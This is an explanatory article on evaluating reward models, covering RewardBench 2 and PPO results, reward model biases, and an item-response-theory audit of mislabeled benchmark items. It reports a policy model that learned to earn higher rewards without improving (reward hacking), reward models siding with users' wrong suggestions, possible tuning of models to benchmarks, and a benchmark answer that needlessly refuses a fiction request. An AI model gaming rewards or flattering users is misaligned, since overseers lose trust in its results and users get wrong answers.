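In the second experiment, Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with PPO, using 17 reward models, and averaged its results on nine tasks. The model scored 54.1 before this training. A version trained directly on the preference data, with no separate reward model, scored 60.3.

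All 17 reward models used the policy model's tokenizer, since combining two tokenizers in PPO is complicated. Most also shared the policy model's lineage, having started from a Tulu model, but three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Two of the Tulu-based models were trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy model after PPO |
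|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu lineage, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama Instruct lineage | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

A very low benchmark score is a reliable warning. The team had trained the poor reward models on reversed preferences, and the worst of them lowered the policy model's score from 54.1 to 38.0. But among the nine well-matched models, a higher score brought no benefit. The best PPO result came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. The correlation within this group is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine points.

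The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores did worse than all nine of these. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so sharing a base model wasn't enough to prevent the loss. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. They tested only one policy model and three mismatched reward models, so the size of the loss could be quite different with other models.

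Other benchmarks had the same weakness. On these 17 reward models, scores on the original RewardBench and RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97, although the deliberately poor models raise that figure. The two benchmarks agreed less on reward models from other developers, which Malik and colleagues say may be a sign that some developers had tuned their models to the old test. These runs don't suggest that RewardBench 2 predicts PPO results much better than the original, so its main advantages are its new prompts and the room it leaves for higher scores.

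Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan to use PPO to copy the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself. A developer would train a reward model with similar data and settings, but start from a model related to their own policy model. For best-of-N sampling, it is reasonable to choose a finished model by its score. Lambert, a co-author, also recommended the benchmark for choosing models to filter training data, according to VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*. Malik and colleagues hold that good accuracy is necessary for reinforcement learning to succeed but doesn't guarantee it.

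### What accuracy misses

Later experiments support that position. *R-Align* (2026) used two judge models with similar scores on several benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, to train separate copies of the same 8-billion-parameter policy model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one policy model kept improving on outside tests. The other's performance collapsed, so it had learned to earn higher rewards without getting better. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a milder case, in which scores on the original RewardBench didn't reliably predict results on a test of difficult chat prompts. A small reward model encouraged longer answers, while a much larger one kept their length stable.

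Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but PPO learns from the differences between them. What matters is the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy model is likely to write:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\right]$$

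Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers drawn at random from the policy model. Suppose the policy model writes answer A half the time and answer B, which is worse, the other half. One reward model scores them 0.52 and 0.50, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the answers correctly, but the variance is 0.0001 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$. With everything else equal, that minimum is about 12 times longer for the first reward model.

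They also prove, in a simplified setting, that a policy model can learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a very inaccurate one. The variance depends on which answers the policy model tends to write, so the best reward model for one policy model may be a poor choice for another. This could help explain the lineage effect in the PPO experiment. The Ties domain rewards well-spaced scores, but it uses a fixed set of answers rather than the policy model's own.

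Reward model mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that a wrong score does little harm if the policy model almost never writes the answer, and that some errors can even help. If the policy model often writes a mediocre answer and seldom the best one, an accurate reward model may keep it writing the mediocre answer for a long time, whereas an unfairly low score for that answer steers it away. They then designed accuracy measures that account for these effects. These measures usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

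*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a different criticism, that studies like RewardBench 2 measure success indirectly, for example with question-answering datasets. This is fair, since a policy model's average score on standard tasks is only a rough measure of whether people prefer its answers.

Reward models can also depend on features unrelated to quality. Malik and colleagues say reward models are surprisingly brittle, citing reWordBench (2025), which tests them on altered inputs, such as inputs with typos. RewardBench 2 uses one wording of each answer, so it can't detect this brittleness.

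Fein and colleagues measured such biases in five reward models, including the RewardBench 2 leader. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When they added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each model had previously answered correctly, the leader preferred the user's wrong answer 31% of the time, and AI2's own 8-billion-parameter reward model did so 58% of the time. Some newer models penalized long answers so heavily that they preferred short wrong ones, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for older models' preference for length.

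Fein and colleagues reduced several of these biases without retraining the models. They found the direction in a model's internal values that corresponds to hedging, for example, and removed that component before the model computed its score. This worked for length, uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list, but not for agreement with the user, which was too entangled with useful information. Removing the three simpler biases together lowered the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark score would hardly notice whether a reward model had these biases.

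## How to find wrong labels in a reward model benchmark

A reward model loses points on RewardBench 2 whenever it disagrees with the marked answer, even if that answer is wrong. The benchmark's team checked many items by hand, but rereading every item in every benchmark would take too long. Developers also build new benchmarks from old ones and copy the mistakes. In an audit first posted in May 2026, Land and Bikel used the responses of 114 models to find the items most likely to have a wrong label.

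The audit covers 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a model can pick the better answer to a prompt. The other three are multiple-choice tests of graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and math (versions of MATH and GSM8K). The models date from 2023 to 2026 and include six reward models. Land and Bikel left out models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were too similar to another model's, since near-copies add little information.

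### Using ability to test a label

If a teacher has marked A as the right answer to an exam question, but the best pupils nearly all choose B and weaker pupils choose A more often, the teacher should check the answer key. On a sound question, better pupils are more likely to choose the marked answer. This holds even for a very hard question, where weak pupils guess and the best do at least a little better.

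Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, makes this idea precise. From one table of right and wrong answers, it estimates both the ability of each test taker and the properties of each item. Land and Bikel use a version with four parameters per item, in which a model chooses the marked answer with probability

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, scaled so that the average model is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The item's difficulty is $b$, and its discrimination $a$ determines how sharply the probability changes with ability near $b$. The logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The floor $c$ is the probability for a very weak model, often close to chance, and the ceiling $d$ is the probability for a very strong one.

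For an item with $a = 2$, $b = 0$ and $c = 0.25$, the probability rises from 0.34 to 0.91 as ability goes from −1 to 1 if the ceiling is 1. If the ceiling is 0, it falls from 0.22 to 0.03, which is the pattern of a wrong label.

Now suppose that a model with ability −1 chooses the marked answer and a model with ability 1 rejects it. The rising curve gives this outcome a probability of 0.34 × 0.09, or about 0.03. The falling curve gives it 0.22 × 0.97, or about 0.21, so it explains the two responses seven times better. Land and Bikel make the same comparison with all the models' responses. For each item, they find the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that fit best with a ceiling of 0, do the same with a ceiling of 1, and calculate

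$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d = 0) - \ell(d = 1)$$

where $\ell$ is the average logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to each model's actual response. They flag an item if the difference is positive. In the example with two models it would be 0.98 without refitting, but real values are much smaller, and an item at 0.3 is already among the most suspicious.

Land and Bikel also tried the seemingly simpler method of estimating the ceiling directly and looking for low values. However, 12,357 of the 19,164 items in the fit had a ceiling above 0.999 and 151 had one below 0.001, which makes it hard to rank items within either group. The estimate can also get stuck on a poor value. One mislabeled item from RewardBench 2 got a ceiling of 0.73, although a ceiling of 0 fit its responses better than a ceiling of 1.

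Wrong labels could also distort the ability estimates, so Land and Bikel estimated abilities from the 16,300 items on which generally stronger models did better. They kept those abilities fixed while fitting each item.

Before the fit, Land and Bikel removed 137 items on which the models' most common answer was tied or invalid. They also removed 1,685 on which all the models other than reward models gave the same answer, because unanimous answers can't show how ability affects the choice. On 27 of the 1,685, the shared answer differed from the one marked correct. Land and Bikel read all 27 and judged 22 to be mislabeled and five to be matters of taste.

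### Results, and the flags in RewardBench 2

To measure how often the indicator is right, Land and Bikel gave GPT-5.4 the arguments of models on both sides of each item and had it classify the label as correct, mislabeled or subjective (more than one answer is defensible). For GPQA Diamond, they instead treated all labels as correct, because judging them takes expert knowledge.

Among the 200 items with the highest indicator values, 95% were mislabeled, excluding subjective items. Land and Bikel also tried a simpler ranking, by how many of the ten strongest models reject the marked answer, and it reached 91.5%. A benchmark team without time for IRT could therefore get most of the benefit from the simple count. The choice of models matters more, since counting disagreement among all models equally reached only 73.5%.

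The indicator flagged 874 items, of which 81% (about 710) were mislabeled or subjective. Among the 18,290 unflagged items the rate was 3%, or roughly 550 items, so the indicator seems to miss more than 40% of the mislabeled or subjective items. It is good at finding the worst labels, but a benchmark with few flags may still contain wrong labels.

For RewardBench 2, the audit used about four fifths of the items in five domains and left out the Ties domain.

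| Domain | Items in the fit | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 112 | 23 | 21% |
| Factuality | 380 | 37 | 10% |
| Focus | 406 | 42 | 10% |
| Math | 147 | 13 | 9% |
| Safety | 328 | 24 | 7% |

Flagged items need review because their labels may still be correct. Land and Bikel read every item with an indicator above 0.05, except those from GPQA, and 63 of these came from RewardBench 2. Some were mislabeled. In one safety item, a user asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The answer marked correct refuses on copyright grounds, while an answer marked wrong writes the outline. Others were false alarms, such as math items where the models' votes were split among several good answers.

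Precise instruction following has the largest share of flagged labels and the lowest reward model scores. Wrong labels may explain part of the shortfall, but they can't explain most of it. Even if all 23 flagged labels were wrong, a reward model that judged every other item correctly would still score 79%, and many good reward models score around 40%.

Manual checks can miss wrong labels. The RewardBench 2 team had checked every math item by hand, yet one of the 27 unanimously rejected answers is in math. The solution marked correct confuses a lowercase $c$ with a capital $C$, and an answer marked wrong handles both correctly.

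### Where wrong labels come from

Many wrong labels come from the rule a benchmark uses to decide which answer is correct. RM-Bench includes concise, detailed and formatted versions of each answer. Its hard items pair a concise correct answer with a long, formatted one that contains a mistake, to test whether a reward model prefers style to substance. Sometimes the concise answer is too short to be useful. For example, one prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The answer marked correct is a single sentence restating the task, while the one marked wrong contains a working program. The indicator flagged 32% of RM-Bench's hard chat items.

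Other errors come from an older source. In one calculus problem, the task is to find how far a hawk's prey travels along a curved path as it falls, and the correct answer is 209.1 metres. When the problem was converted to a multiple-choice question with ten options for the benchmark MMLU-Pro, 198.7 was marked as correct. JudgeBench took both the question and the wrong key from MMLU-Pro. It compares an answer of 198.7 with one of 202.7, so neither is right.

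Some items have no single best answer. In a GSM8K problem, James hires a carriage for three paid hours. The first costs $15 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". If the price doubles every hour, James pays 15 + 30 + 60 = $105. If each later hour costs twice the first hour's price, he pays 15 + 30 + 30 = $75. GSM8K marks $75 as correct, but most models choose $105. Land and Bikel say that ambiguous examples may still be usable for training, where the noise averages out over many examples. They are a poor basis for ranking models, because a benchmark scores models as if every label were correct.

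### Reward models and the Skywork anomaly

The same fit can show where a model does better or worse than its overall ability suggests. Land and Bikel kept the item parameters fixed and estimated each model's ability separately on each part of the benchmarks. The reward models did relatively well on preference tests, especially RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench's safety items, and relatively badly on the multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 on the ability scale.

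Land and Bikel conclude that reward models specialize in stylistic preference rather than factual knowledge. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they specialize at all. The preference tests also contain math and factual questions. The multiple-choice tests use an unusual format, in which the reward model scores each option as if it were an assistant's reply, and unfamiliarity with that format could cause some of the difference in results between the two kinds of test.

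A good judge should usually reject a wrong label. On flagged preference items, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, agreed with the marked answer 78% of the time, compared with only 38% for the other reward models. Land and Bikel found no similar effect on the factual tests.

They consider two explanations. One is accidental contamination, in which the training data contained benchmark items or close copies, so the model learned the wrong labels along with the right ones. The other is over-optimization, in which Skywork selected data or models that did well on these benchmarks, or used synthetic data shaped by them. Both would lead to the same choices on the flagged items, so nobody can tell from the responses which one happened. Skywork released the training data for an earlier generation of its reward models but not for V2, so outsiders can't check whether the V2 data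 contains the items.

Skywork does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. Its paper *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), last revised in March 2026, two months before the audit, describes checks for contamination. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report removing training examples that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched both prompts and answers for overlaps as short as five words, used a language model to discard chance matches, and found no real contamination. These results make verbatim copying less likely, but a search for shared words can miss a paraphrased question and can't detect over-optimization.

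Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, had already raised doubts about the V2 models. JudgeBench's knowledge questions include an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen option five times. Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters, which should not affect which answer is better. The accuracy of an experimental Skywork model, trained on about 40 million pairs, fell from 80.5% to 66.9%. The standard version, trained on 26 million, fell from 74.7% to 70.1%, and three other Skywork models lost between 5.5 and 5.9 points.

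This suggests that the experimental model had adapted to JudgeBench's format, although the test has only 154 questions and Wang says the result doesn't prove gaming. Land and Bikel use a model name that could refer to either the standard or the experimental version, so it is unclear how much Wang's result supports theirs.

A reward model may also agree with wrong labels without having seen the items. RM-Bench supplies 374 of the 503 preference items with an indicator above 0.05, so the 78% probably reflects behaviour on RM-Bench more than on RewardBench 2. Many of RM-Bench's wrong labels favour an answer that is too short, so a reward model with a strong preference for short answers would agree with them. Fein and colleagues found such a preference in some newer reward models. The base model also affects results. On RM-Bench's hard items, Liu and colleagues report a score of 86.5 for the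 standard Llama version but 70.1 for a Qwen3 model of the same size trained on the same pairs. Land and Bikel acknowledge that a model can share a benchmark's labelling habits for other reasons, and they treat high agreement as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

### How far to trust the flags

The most serious objection to the audit is that a language model, GPT-5.4, judged its results. The indicator flags items on which strong models reject the marked answer. GPT-5.4 is also a strong model, so it may agree with them because it shares their mistaken preferences. Land and Bikel repeated the analysis without GPT-5.4's responses. The ranking hardly changed, and precision in the top 100 stayed at 98%. So GPT-5.4's responses didn't produce the ranking, but GPT-5.4 still judged the results of the second run. Land and Bikel acknowledge that the test can't rule out biases that all the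 models share.

Their manual review gives some protection against this, and also showed that GPT-5.4 makes mistakes. One RewardBench 2 prompt requires at least ten palindromes of five or more letters. The marked answer has only seven valid ones, and an alternative comes closer with eight. GPT-5.4 accepted the marked answer, apparently because it relied on other models' wrong counts.

Strong models can also agree on a wrong answer. If they all make the same plausible mistake while weak models guess at random, the responses look exactly like those to a mislabeled item. GPQA Diamond is a good place to look for this, because experts wrote its questions to have tempting wrong options. The indicator flagged six of its 165 items, or 4%. Land and Bikel assumed that GPQA's labels were correct, so they count all six as false alarms, although some could be real errors.

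The method also needs many models. Land and Bikel repeated the analysis with smaller groups of models that covered the same range of ability and measured precision in the top 100.

| Number of models | IRT indicator | Disagreement among the ten strongest | Indicator's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 9.0 |
| 57 | 97.0% | 88.0% | 9.0 |
| 29 | 90.0% | 86.2% | 3.8 |
| 15 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 0.5 |
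| 7 | 71.0% | 75.0% | −4.0 |

With about 60 models, the indicator works almost as well as with 114, but with 15 it has no real advantage over the simple count. With seven models, the count uses all of them. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated benchmark results under 18,000 conditions. They found that the IRT software that can handle large benchmarks may give unreliable results for individual items when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly spread. They did not test Land and Bikel's indicator, which depends only on comparing two fits for each item.

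The audit also gives each model a single ability for all subjects. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, show that this can hide differences in what models are good at. Two models with 70 billion parameters differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. If the strongest models overall are weak at one kind of task, the indicator could flag sound items of that kind. AI2's BenchMIRT method estimates several abilities, which might reduce this problem.

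The best outside support for the general approach comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025). Truong, Tu and colleagues assume that a model's average score summarizes its ability well. If so, models that get one question right should tend to do better on the others, so no two questions should be negatively correlated. The researchers flag questions whose average correlation with the rest is unusually low.

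Human experts, including two medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. They confirmed problems in up to 42 of the 50 questions per benchmark, or 84%. Some of the problems were grading errors rather than wrong labels. In one GSM8K question, for example, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

This can't be compared directly with Land and Bikel's 95%, because the benchmarks, the judges and the definition of a problem differed. But Land and Bikel tested a similar method on their own data, ranking items by how poorly the responses correlated with the models' accuracy on other items. It matched their indicator in the top 100, with 98%, but fell behind in the top 200, with 88%. Because the two approaches use much the same signal, the human reviews in *Fantastic Bugs* make it more plausible that low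 correlations point to real faults. Land and Bikel's method seems to produce a better ranking further down the list.

### Advice for benchmark builders

Land and Bikel recommend that builders read the items with the most disagreement before releasing a benchmark, and recheck the labels of any older dataset they convert or extend. Builders should also avoid mechanical rules that reward an answer for meeting a formal requirement when another answer is better. The RM-Bench example shows that even a rule with a sensible purpose can cause this problem.

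After release, maintainers can repeat the analysis whenever stronger models appear. They don't have to rerun the older models if someone has saved their responses to each item. Land and Bikel have published their model responses and a list of suspect items, and a Stanford site has item-level results from 188 test takers for Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2. Truong and colleagues suggest using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and updating the selection every quarter.

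If a model agrees unusually often with labels that stronger, independent models reject, Land and Bikel also advise teams that choose models by benchmark score to examine the model's training data, its synthetic data and how its developers selected it before treating a high score as real progress.
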